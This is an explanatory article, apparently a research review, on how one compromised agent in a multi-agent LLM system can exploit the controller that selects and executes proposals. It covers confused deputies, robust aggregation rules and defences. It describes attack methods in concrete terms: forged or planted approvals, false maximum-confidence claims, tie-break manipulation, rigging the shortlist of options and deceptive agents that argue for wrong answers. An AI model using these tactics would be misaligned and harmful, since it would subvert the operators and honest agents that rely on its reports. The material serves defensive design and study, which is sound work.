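# Selection-and-execution controllers in multi-agent LLM systems: how one compromised agent can trigger system-wide actions

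## What the controller does and why one agent can matter

In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), work on shared tasks and affect one another's results. A language model by itself only produces text. Surrounding software makes it an agent by turning that text into actions and returning the outcome as new input, so the model can plan, act, observe and try again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary call to a model.

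In some multi-agent LLM systems, several agents suggest actions, and a single component, the controller, chooses one and has it run under the controller's own permissions. This keeps powerful credentials in one place and lets the controller choose among several suggestions. But it also lets every agent influence the component with the most authority. An attacker who takes over one agent gets that agent's permissions, which may be trivial, and may also be able to exploit the controller's.

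### From proposal to result

A proposer is an agent whose output the controller considers but that does not itself execute the resulting action. The controller applies a selection rule, a procedure that turns several proposals, scores or votes into one decision. The executor carries out that decision, which requires executable authority, the credentials and permissions needed to put it into effect. The executor is often part of the controller, or a tool that runs on the controller's credentials.

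A hypothetical company has 200 servers. Five agents monitor them and propose maintenance, such as restarting a machine, installing a patch or deleting old logs. Each agent can directly change only 10 servers, but the controller can change all 200.

In each cycle, the agents read any information about the servers' condition (logs, support tickets, notices from software vendors), and each writes a proposal. The controller selects one of the five. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on choosing safe actions for LLM agents, calls this moment the commitment point. The controller has only the information available before the action is carried out. In some of the paper's benchmarks, that includes test runs of each proposal in a restored copy of the environment, which a company with 200 live servers may not be able to do.

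The system next checks whether the action is permitted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, assigns this check to a reference monitor, a component outside the language model that permits or rejects each requested action according to a policy. Some systems also ask a person to approve the action. If nothing stops the action, the executor runs it, and the agents receive the result (a success message, an error, a changed file) to use in the next round.

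That return path also lets an attacker use a successful action to influence later proposals. Suppose the action alters a log that all five agents read. In the next round, the four honest agents will write proposals based partly on the attacker's text. *PROVISO* deals with this through provenance, the record of which sources influenced a piece of data. It treats everything an agent writes after reading outside content, including its own reasoning, as having outside provenance.

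A malicious proposal therefore has to pass several steps, and passing one does not guarantee passing the next. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates two of these steps, approval and execution. Its pipeline has a Supervisor that passes each task along, a Researcher that gathers material, a Validator that approves or refuses, and an Executor with access to an email database. The experiment replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. With no further check, all 24 unsafe tasks in the test set reached execution in each of three repetitions. When the Executor was changed to require a signed token for the specific task and consult a separate policy, no unsafe task ran, even though the Validator was still compromised.

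The 100% doesn't measure how easily an attacker can persuade a model, because the forged approvals never went through one. When the researchers instead planted a fake approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved, the Validator approved no unsafe tasks, even without the extra check, but the planted text also led it to refuse 59% of legitimate tasks. The experiment doesn't test selection either, because the pipeline has no competing proposals. It does show that a compromised decision need not lead to a harmful action, since a designer can put a check between them. The policy in the main runs copied the labels that the researchers used for scoring, so the 0% would be weak evidence on its own, but a hand-written policy with no access to those labels gave the same result.

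### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controller is a fixed program, such as Safin and colleagues' Supervisor, which makes no language model calls and always invokes the other components in the same order. Agents cannot change that order, but forged content still passes from one component to the next, as it did in their undefended runs. A predictable controller therefore does not protect against a bad approval.

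A controller written in ordinary code can also leave more decisions to the agents. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) models the controller as a program that, at each step, picks an agent based on the system's current state, assembles the text that agent will see, reads the reply and updates the state. The reply can therefore determine who acts next or whether the run ends. The paper splits each reply into a control channel, whose value the program checks against a small valid set, and a data channel of free text, which the program never uses for such decisions. This split is meant to prevent accidental damage when prompts are rewritten automatically, and the paper states explicitly that a valid control value need not be a good one. A compromised agent can return a valid value that still names the wrong target.

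A router chooses which agent will handle a request, whereas other controllers choose among finished proposals. Reid and colleagues found routers in some customer-facing systems, where they typically make a single hand-off, passing the whole original request to a specialist. Choosing an agent can also give it authority. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how displayed identity affects delegation, points out that selecting a subagent also determines the permissions it receives.

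A third design uses a language model to judge the proposals or combine several into one. The selection then depends on how the model responds to text that the attacker has partly written, and an engineer cannot check the rule by reading a few lines of code. The attacker can write a proposal that argues for its own selection, cites evidence that does not exist, or claims that somebody has already approved it.

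An orchestrator does all this and also assigns the work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test systems, a leader agent sends sections of a scientific paper to three workers, decides at each step whether to send more or stop, and then merges their comments into a review. Such a controller chooses which agents make proposals and what they see, then chooses among the results. Influence over an orchestrator can therefore affect later assignments as well as the current decision.

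These designs are less widespread than the research literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted a small, informal sample of companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts several workers on parts of a problem. The market is changing quickly, but for now laboratory pipelines are better treated as tests of a design than as examples of what most firms run.

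### Where the attacker stands

How much an attacker can do depends on the point of entry. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four starting positions. One, the authorized user who misuses the ordinary interface, raises mostly different questions and is not covered here. The other three apply easily to the server company.

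- **Outside content.** The attacker controls something the agents read, such as a support ticket or a vendor's web page, and hides instructions in it.
- **A compromised member.** The attacker controls what one of the five agents outputs.
- **Compromised infrastructure.** The attacker controls a shared component: the store of common data, the router, or the controller itself, in which case there is no need to win any selection.

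The distinction between outside content and a compromised member is not sharp, because an instruction hidden in a ticket may cause the agent that reads it to produce outputs that serve the attacker. Yang and colleagues trace an attack of this sort in which trusted agents relay external text to an agent that can run code or send email, and each hand-off looks acceptable on its own.

The compromised member is the main case here, partly because it is the harsher test. An attacker with full control of an agent's output can write anything that a hidden instruction could have made the agent write, and can keep adjusting it. A design that contains this attacker should also contain an injected ticket that reaches the same agent, but the reverse does not hold. Yang and colleagues note that two attackers who each control a member may still differ in whether they can alter shared data, change the routing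 or use delegated authority. A security claim about "one bad agent" therefore needs to specify these powers.

In the same survey, Yang and colleagues propose testing whether the multi-agent arrangement is to blame for the damage by comparing the harm with and without the relation between the agents. If the harm stays about the same without it, the system merely inherited a weakness of the single agent. If the harm was already possible without the interaction, but the interaction made it more likely or larger, they call the effect interaction-amplified. In the server company, an attacker who has compromised the agent can change 10 servers without the controller, so any changes beyond those 10 come through the controller.

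### Borrowed authority

Computer security has called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

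No component malfunctioned. The user could not have overwritten the file directly, and the compiler would not have done so unprompted. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence to write to its home directory, with no way to specify which one it was using for which purpose. He considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names but rejected the idea because the list would need revising whenever somebody added a sensitive file. He preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant access to it. A user could then specify an output file only by giving the compiler the right to write to it.

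A controller that executes other agents' proposals is in the same position as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for a confused deputy in terms of a user and an agent. If R is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, the agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. If the compromised proposer takes the user's place and the controller takes the agent's, the condition holds for 190 of the 200 servers.

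Language models make the old problem harder in some respects. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, authority passes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services, and malicious requests arrive inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent but drops the job's read-only restriction. The payment service receives valid credentials and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

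One response is to give the deputy fewer privileges. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a limit on the damage from accident or error, so it does not depend on anybody spotting an attack. They paired it with complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Without this rule, a request could bypass the check, and narrow permissions would offer little protection.

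Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents. A developer can list a conventional program's permissions in advance because the program does a known set of things. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, often incompletely, and works out the details along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating such a task into a precise and sufficiently narrow policy as an open research problem. In practice, a platform can therefore permit more than anybody has asked for. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) uses P for the actions the software permits and D for the smaller set that an agent's instructions assign to it, and studies agents that can take actions in P but outside D even with no attacker involved. Those extra actions are valuable to an attacker because they enlarge the blast radius, the set of resources that a compromise or a faulty action can affect. The server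 company's controller may well need access to all 200 machines over a month, but it seldom needs all of them for one action.

### How far one proposal reaches

A simple formula brings the steps together. Suppose the compromised agent submits a proposal that would change every server the controller can touch. Then:

**expected reach = controller's reach × chance that the controller selects the malicious proposal × chance that the proposal then passes the later checks**

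If the chance of selection is 0.3 and the chance of passing the checks is 0.5, the expected reach is 200 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 servers, three times the 10 the agent could change by itself. The company and the figures are hypothetical. This calculation counts servers, but a harm-amplification ratio would have to compare actual damage.

The average comes from the attacker reaching no servers in 85 cycles out of 100 and all 200 in the other 15. The controller can be worth attacking even when the combined chance of success is well below 15%. At 5%, the expected reach already equals the agent's own 10 servers. The cycle also repeats, so the attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent and nobody notices the failures, five attempts at 15% give a 56% chance of at least one success.

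Multiplying the two chances is safe only if the second is the chance that a proposal passes the checks *given that the controller has selected it*. A company might instead test its checks on a separate collection of malicious proposals, find that half get through, and use 0.5 in the formula. But the proposals the controller selects are not a random sample, so they may pass at a different rate. With the same two measured rates, the expected reach could double to 60 servers if whatever persuades the controller also gets every selected proposal past the checks, or fall to zero if the checks catch every proposal the controller selects.

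There is some reason to fear the worse end of that range when language models do both jobs. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula, but it suggests that a second model is a weaker safeguard than its error rate alone would imply.

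Designers can reduce each factor. A selection rule that lowers the chance of choosing the malicious proposal from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the expected reach to 10 servers. Checks that let through one selected proposal in ten instead of half would, on their own, cut it to 6. Both improvements rest on estimates of how a system behaves under attack, and an attacker who finds a better argument can undo them. Limiting the controller's reach sets a maximum that doesn't depend on those estimates. If the controller's credentials cover only 20 servers per action, the expected reach is 3, and even a proposal that wins every time and passes every check cannot touch more than 20. However, a legitimate patch for the whole fleet now takes ten actions. A patient attacker can also use ten actions, and if each targets a new group of 20, the expected total returns to 30 servers, but the company has nine intervals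 between actions in which to notice the attack.

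## How the selection rule can let one agent decide

The calculation at the end of the previous section gave the controller a 0.3 chance of selecting the malicious proposal, but that chance depends heavily on the selection rule. Under some rules, an agent can raise it to 1 by reporting a false number, even if its proposal is unconvincing. Under others, the same lie has very little effect as long as most agents are honest.

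### One false rating among five

Suppose five agents rate the safety of a proposed action, and the controller approves the action if the combined rating is at least 25. Four honest agents give ratings of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and a compromised agent gives 100. The mean is 146 / 5 = 29.2, so a controller that averages the ratings approves an action that no honest agent rated above 13.

The median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is 12. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 11, 12 and 13, which also average 12, so the controller refuses under either rule.

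The median would still be 12 if the liar had entered a million, because one liar among five cannot move the middle rating outside the range of the honest ones. The liar can still move it within that range. A rating of 0 instead of 100 would lower both the median and the trimmed mean to 11. That makes no difference when approval requires 25, but it would decide the outcome if approval required 12.

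Statisticians compare rules of this kind by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that somebody must control to push the result arbitrarily far. One input is enough to do this to the mean, however many honest ones there are, while the median requires control of half of all inputs. A trimmed mean withstands as many false ratings as it discards from each end. The next table replaces honest ratings in the example with further ratings of 100.

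| Ratings | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 100 | 29.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | 46.6 | 12 | 41 |
| 10, 11, 100, 100, 100 | 64.2 | 100 | 70.3 |

It takes two liars to defeat the trimmed mean and three to defeat the median. Once liars are in the majority, no one can tell from the ratings alone which group is honest. The trimmed mean is still useful because it uses more of the honest ratings than the median does, so it is less affected by ordinary random error.

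Breakdown points are calculated for a liar who can submit any number. If a controller rejects ratings outside a fixed scale, one liar among n agents can move the mean by at most the width of the scale divided by n. On a scale from 0 to 20, the liar in the example could raise the mean only to 13.2. A scale from 0 to 100 wouldn't help, because a rating of 100 is valid and already high enough.

### Why weights do not rescue the average

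Giving less weight to agents that seem less trustworthy can't stop one agent from controlling the average if every agent has a fixed, non-zero weight. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, which studies the training of a machine-learning model across many computers, or workers. Each worker proposes an adjustment to the model as a long list of numbers (a vector), and a central server combines the proposals and applies the result. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning they can behave arbitrarily, including by lying.

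The proof takes one line. Suppose the server computes

**F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ**

where V₁ to Vₙ are the proposals and λ₁ to λₙ are the weights. The last worker wants the result to be some vector U, and submits

**Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ**

When the server adds up the weighted proposals, the honest ones cancel and F equals U. In the rating example every weight is 1/5, so a liar who wants a mean of exactly 25 submits 5 × 25 − 46 = 79. If the controller cuts the liar's weight to 0.01 and shares the rest equally, the liar can still get 25 by submitting about 1,362. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the controller would have to know which agent is lying. Hitting U exactly also requires knowing the honest proposals, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does. A liar without that knowledge can still submit an enormous value.

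This result applies when a controller gives proposals numerical ratings and combines the ratings linearly, unless a fixed scale limits them. It doesn't apply directly to a controller that picks one of five written proposals, since "restart server 12" and "delete the old logs" can't be averaged.

The second part of the paper is closer to the controller's problem because it covers rules that select an existing proposal instead of blending them. One natural rule selects the proposal with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one liar but not two. Suppose three honest agents submit 10, 11 and 12, one liar submits 1,000, and a second submits 258.25. The first liar gives up any chance of selection in order to move the mean of all five numbers to 258.25, its accomplice's value. The proposal nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule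 selects the second liar's proposal.

Blanchard and colleagues responded with a rule called Krum. If the designer expects at most f liars among n agents, Krum scores each proposal by its total squared distance from only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and selects the proposal with the lowest score. In the original rating example, which uses the two nearest neighbours, the ratings 11 and 12 each score 2, the ratings 10 and 13 each score 5, and the false rating of 100 scores 15,313. Krum therefore selects 11 or 12, and a distant accomplice can no longer help a liar. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so withstanding one liar takes five agents and withstanding two takes seven. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a guarantee for a slightly altered Krum that covers any minority of liars, though the guarantee weakens as they approach half.

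Krum's original proof also requires the honest proposals to lie close together relative to the size of the correct adjustment. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack for cases where they don't. The attackers all submit the average of the honest proposals multiplied by a small negative number. This proposal is close enough to the scattered honest proposals for Krum to select it, but it moves the model in the wrong direction.

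Written answers have the same weakness. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, converted agents' answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and accepted a group of answers only if they lay within 0.65 radians of a central one. The attacks falsified the agent's reasoning but kept its verdict. When agents wrote their explanations in free text, a tenth of the honest answers were more than 0.992 radians from the centre, while the typical attack was between 0.58 and 0.85. Any radius wide enough to admit nearly all the honest answers would also have admitted most of the attacks. A stricter output format made the honest answers about 20 times less scattered but did not move the attacks, so the typical attack was then farther from the centre than most honest answers.

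A controller that requires proposals in fixed fields, such as an action and a target, is therefore more likely to detect a proposal that differs from the rest. But the size of the difference doesn't reliably show how harmful a proposal is. "Restart server 12" and "restart server 112" are nearly identical as text, yet one of them might take down the payment system.

### Counting votes

Under plurality, the controller selects the option with the most votes. A liar has one vote, and no number it claims can give that vote more weight. The liar can decide the result only if the honest votes are close. If they are split two against two, the liar casts the deciding fifth vote. If one option leads by a single vote, the liar can force a tie and leave the outcome to the tie-break. Plurality has no fixed breakdown point, because the number of liars it withstands depends on the size of the honest lead.

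Attackers can exploit a tie-break, as Xu and Ounis discovered in their own protocol. In their example, eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five say it is insufficient and three say it supports the claim. Two liars vote with the three, making the vote five to five, and the published tie-break favours "support". The protocol then issues a valid certificate for the honest minority's answer, although two of the five agents behind it are liars. A four-line code fix requires the winning side to lead by at least one vote. It lowered the share of rounds that ended in a decision by two percentage points in one test mode and not at all in the other. A controller can apply the same rule by doing nothing after a tie, which is a reasonable default when waiting is safe.

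A larger problem is that votes only add up if agents vote for the same proposal. If the five server agents each write their own, the controller may receive five different proposals with one vote each, leaving the tie-break rule to decide. If that rule favours the proposal that arrived first, the attacker can win by submitting first. Designers can avoid this by having the agents vote on a common list of options, but someone has to write that list.

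### When agents report their own confidence

Another way to break ties between proposals is to ask each agent how confident it is. The simplest such rule selects the proposal with the highest self-reported score, so a dishonest agent can win by always claiming the maximum. At worst, that agent ties with an honest one that is also certain. The rule works only if every agent reports honestly, and even then it favours overconfident agents.

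Confidence-weighted rules combine the scores of all the agents that support a proposal, and the formula they use can change which proposal wins. Suppose four honest agents propose the same restart with confidence 0.9, and a compromised agent proposes deleting the logs with confidence 1.0. If the controller adds the scores, the restart wins by 3.6 to 1.0. If it averages them, the deletion wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Adding is safer, but only when the honest agents agree. If they propose four different restarts, each restart scores 0.9 and the deletion wins under both formulas.

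*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CP-WBFT, which selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. Before this selection, each agent compares its confidence with that of the agents it can communicate with and adopts the answer of any that are more confident. A lying agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 gains from both stages, because honest agents that adopt its false answer also spread it.

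Zheng and colleagues reported strong results with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, but those six were weaker models making ordinary mistakes, not attackers. Each task used ten questions chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. In the most successful version, one in seven initial answers was correct, and every final answer was correct after all the agents had exchanged answers. The method let one agent override six others. This is useful when the confident agent is right, but an attacker could use it to control the outcome through a single agent.

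That version estimated confidence with a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, so a lying agent could not simply report a higher number. However, the operator needs access to the internals of every agent's model, and the experiment included no attacker trying to fool the classifier. A second version asked the models to state their confidence in writing, and it was less reliable even without liars. With all seven agents connected, it raised accuracy from 70% to 90% on the mathematics questions but only from about 26% to 30% on questions about safe responses.

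*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an agent that lies about its confidence. The main experiments used seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed confidence 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. That average includes the adversary, whose answers were always wrong, so the highest possible score was 85.7%. Accuracy among the four strong agents, all running GPT-5, fell from 85% to 17%.

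The adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, and the honest agents adopted it because the selection rule did not depend on the answer's content.

A fall of 55 points is too large to be due to chance, even in a sample of only thirty questions. On a much larger set of commonsense questions with smaller open models, accuracy fell 12 points, from 46.7% to 34.7%. The weak agents can't account for the failure either. In a test on competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues used four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries, with no weak agents. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents began with every answer correct and ended with 10% correct.

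### Scoring by the receiver

Lee and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer between 0 and 1. The agents then exchange answers, without reporting any confidence scores, and go through three steps.

1. **Score.** Each agent uses its own model to rate every answer it received.
2. **Filter.** The agent looks at the answers it rated below its own and discards the lowest, up to a preset number F.
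3. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer at 0.9 and the other six agents' answers at 0.95, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest-scoring answers and reconsiders its own in light of the other three. In the experiments, the agents repeated this cycle six times, which took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent had answered once.

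On the same 30-question test, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the exchange, but it varied in between. The strong agents dropped from 83% to 67% after the first round and were at 70% after the fifth before recovering in the sixth. If the exchange had stopped one round earlier, the overall average would have been about 62%. That is still far better than 14.3%, but the "no loss" finding applies more to the sixth round than to the method as a whole.

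The method has a mathematical guarantee for a reliable agent connected to at most F unreliable ones. Every answer that passes the agent's filter has a score at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. An answer with a lower score could pass only if F others were below it, and the agent would then have more than F unreliable neighbours.

The guarantee depends on how accurately agents score answers. If an agent rates a false answer at 0.9 and a correct one at 0.6, the false answer survives and may displace the correct one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and stay wrong. Their adversary barely tested this because it answered an unrelated question, and such answers are easy to score low. An attacker who writes a plausible answer to the right question poses a harder problem, which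 the next section covers.

In the competition mathematics test, the accuracy of the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 100% to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus, so they would have done better without the exchange. A simple plurality vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three, using seven model calls per question. The vote works here because the honest agents were in the majority, were all correct, and gave answers that a program could match exactly, but proposed actions can rarely be matched that way.

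Self-Anchored Consensus has no controller, but a system that has one can use it to score the agents' responses. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among the responses of three agents. It computes a trust score for each response based on whether previously validated claims support it, whether the other agents agree, and how far the conversation has drifted. No injected instruction got past the controller in 500 turns. However, the attacker plants text in material that all three agents read, so the result is little evidence of how well the controller would handle one agent that lies while the other two are honest.

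A controller can also weight an agent's vote by its past performance. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) proposes weighting votes by the quality of an agent's responses and how much the system trusts it. A newly added malicious agent would start with little influence, but an attacker who takes over an established agent would inherit its good reputation, at least until the weights reflect the agent's new behavior.

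### Control over which options exist

All these rules choose from a given set of options, so an attacker who controls that set may not need to interfere with the choice. Suppose an attacker has a foothold on one of the company's servers, and the safest response is to disconnect that server. A compromised agent that prepares the shortlist gives the controller only two options, restarting the server or leaving it alone. Both comply with company policy, and even if the other agents vote honestly, the attacker keeps the foothold.

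De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this kind of influence selection power. They define it as the capacity to shape the candidate options, control which of them reach the decision-maker, and frame the reasons given for each. They use the term "cosmetic alignment" for cases where every option on the list passes the rules but the outcomes still drift systematically from what the organisation intended. A check on the final action can't detect this, because the action's only fault is that a better option was missing from the list.

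Their design, which they developed at the bank Santander, takes the list away from the agent. A fixed program generates more candidates than the system needs. The agent scores them and gives reasons for and against each, but it can't add or remove any. Another program, the governed reducer, then narrows the list in six stages:

1. It removes candidates that break a fixed policy.
2. It rescales the scores, or replaces them with equal weights if they are too spread out.
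3. It drops any candidate that a rival matches on every measure and beats on at least one.
4. It groups the rest by category and caps the number from each.
5. It removes candidates that fall below a minimum on any measure.
6. It draws from the remainder in a weighted lottery.

A separate service fixes the random number for the lottery before the agent starts scoring and reveals it afterwards, so the agent can't tailor its scores to the draw. A final step shuffles the order of the options and blocks the output if required disclosures are missing.

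De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They counted an attack as successful if it biased the options presented without triggering a block. With all the protections on, 45% of attacks succeeded. Attacks on the order of the options never worked in any configuration, and one-sided reasons worked 30% of the time. Falsely rating every candidate just above the minimum, so that all survived and the differences between them disappeared, succeeded in 75% of runs.

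Inflating the scores of a favoured candidate succeeded in 83% of runs. The system blocked the other 17%, so this attack worked every time the system produced any output. The reducer's second stage is meant to stop this attack, but switching it off raised the overall attack success rate only from 45% to 49%, a small difference given how few runs there were. Two stricter configurations, one with a very high minimum risk score and one with an extra required disclosure, stopped every attack, but only by blocking every run.

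The results also remained heavily concentrated on certain candidates. The researchers measured concentration as the probability that the most favoured candidate appears among the final options, minus an equal share (one divided by the number of final options). This index averaged 0.814 with all protections on, so the favoured candidate must have appeared more than 81% of the time on average. The index was also high, at 0.680, in runs with no attack, so attackers were not the main cause. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz argue that they aimed to prevent an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, not to make all outcomes equally likely, and they note that a small pool of candidates can exaggerate concentration. Even so, a lottery in which the same candidate nearly always appears only weakly limits the agent that scores the candidates.

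They ran no test in which the agent leaves out a good option, because their design prevents it. This argument is sound for the scoring agent, but the program that generates the candidates, and whoever maintains it, can now leave options out. In the experiments, that program chose from a fixed pool according to how well each candidate matched the task, so an attacker who can influence the task description might still cause it to omit a good option. A fixed pool also removes much of the reason for having several agents make proposals, since none of them can suggest a remedy that the designers didn't foresee.

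## When a language model combines the proposals

A language model can work with remedies that the designers didn't foresee. It can read five different plans for the same server problem, compare the reasons behind them and write a single plan, without ratings or matching votes. But it doesn't limit one agent's influence the way a median, or a mean on a fixed scale, does. It gives the proposals no fixed weights, so depending on a proposal's content, it may ignore the proposal or adopt it even if the other four agents object.

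*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) gives two examples that show how widely the results can vary. In one, a user had 12 eggs, dropped 2 and ate 5. A deceptive agent argued at length that 5.8 eggs remained, but the model combining the answers still gave the correct answer, 5. In the other, a user asked which soil suits a cactus. The honest agents recommended a sandy mix that drains well, while a deceptive agent argued for clay and silt and cited research that its instructions allowed it to make up. The combining model described an ongoing debate and suggested a compromise containing some of each, which no agent had proposed.

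Combining proposals like this is a particular problem when the controller acts on the result. Suppose one server agent proposes restarting the database and a compromised agent proposes deleting old backups to free up space. The model may write a plan that does both, in an order that neither agent suggested. Checking only the individual proposals would miss that plan, so the check has to cover what the model writes.

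### One deceptive agent in a Mixture of Agents

Wolf and colleagues studied Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 design in which language models answer in layers. In their "3-3-1" version, three agents answer the question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and an aggregator reads the second set and writes the final answer. A single deceptive agent in the second layer is one of seven models but writes a third of the answers the aggregator reads.

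One of their two tests used 500 hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The aggregator couldn't see the passage. Honest agents knew the correct answer and could hint at it but not state it. Deceptive agents came in two types:

- **Promoters** received a wrong answer labelled as correct and argued for it, much as an agent might after reading falsified data.
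- **Opposers** also argued against the correct answer, and didn't have to stick to the passage. They are closer to an agent under an attacker's control.

Besides accuracy, the researchers measured three rates. The deception success rate is the share of all questions on which the aggregator chose the deceptive agent's answer. The recovery rate is the share of the aggregator's original errors that the other agents helped it correct. The deception corruption rate is the share of previously correct answers that deception made incorrect.

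In the worst case, the researchers split the passage so that each agent in a layer saw a different part. With Mixtral 8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy was 37.9% without help and 92.8% with honest agents. One opposer in the second layer cut accuracy to 44.3%. The aggregator chose the opposer's answer on 49.6% of questions, which accounted for about nine in ten of its errors.

That result comes from a setting that favours the attacker in several ways. In the settings below, accuracy with only honest agents was between 92.8% and 97.4%, but the damage from one deceptive agent varied widely.

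| Passage | Aggregator | Deceptive agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Llama 3.1 70B | Promoter | 96.4% |
| Whole | Llama 3.1 70B | Opposer | 87.8% |
| Split | Llama 3.1 70B | Opposer | 80.2% |
| Split | Llama 3.1 70B | Opposer that ignores other agents' answers | 68.5% |
| Split | Mixtral 8x22B | Opposer that ignores other agents' answers | 44.3% |

Splitting the passage probably helps the opposer lie because no other agent in its layer can check its claims about its own part. When the researchers removed the opposer and its part of the passage from the worst case, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 89.4%, so missing information doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

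The opposers' position also mattered. Three opposers in the first layer cut the Llama 70B system's accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, directly before the aggregator, cut it only to 64.2%. The second-layer opposers argued less deceptively because they had read honest answers from the first layer. When the researchers hid those answers from them, accuracy fell to 9.0%. A real attacker with full control of an agent's output can also ignore honest input, so the agents closest to the controller deserve the most protection.

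The other test used the 805 open-ended questions in AlpacaEval 2.0. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted because such judges tend to favour longer answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator in a system of honest agents. When one second-layer agent, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, was made deceptive, the system's score fell to 37.9%, slightly below what the 70B model scored alone.

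Larger aggregators were more robust only on the multiple-choice test. With the whole passage available, one opposer lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama aggregator's score by 26 points, the 70-billion version's by 10 and the 405-billion version's by 7. On AlpacaEval, one deceptive agent lowered the same three models' scores by 6.2, 4.5 and 4.5 points, and the differences between these drops are within the margin of error. The way the tasks differ may explain this, although the experiments didn't test it. An aggregator can reject a bad argument outright on the multiple-choice test, but on AlpacaEval it is instructed to synthesize all the answers, so even a capable model may include some of the false material.

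### Removing the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that need no examples of known attacks. Dropout & Vote runs the aggregator on every possible subset of the three texts and takes a majority vote over the results. There are seven subsets, and the liar appears in four of them. Suppose the aggregator is always right when the liar is absent and always wrong when it reads the liar alone. The vote then fails only if the liar also wins in all three mixed subsets. If it wins each of these independently with probability p,

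**P(correct) = 1 − p³**

In the worst case above, the aggregator was wrong 56% of the time. Setting p = 0.56 gives a predicted accuracy of about 82%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. The wins are probably not independent, since a lie that works in one subset is likely to work in another.

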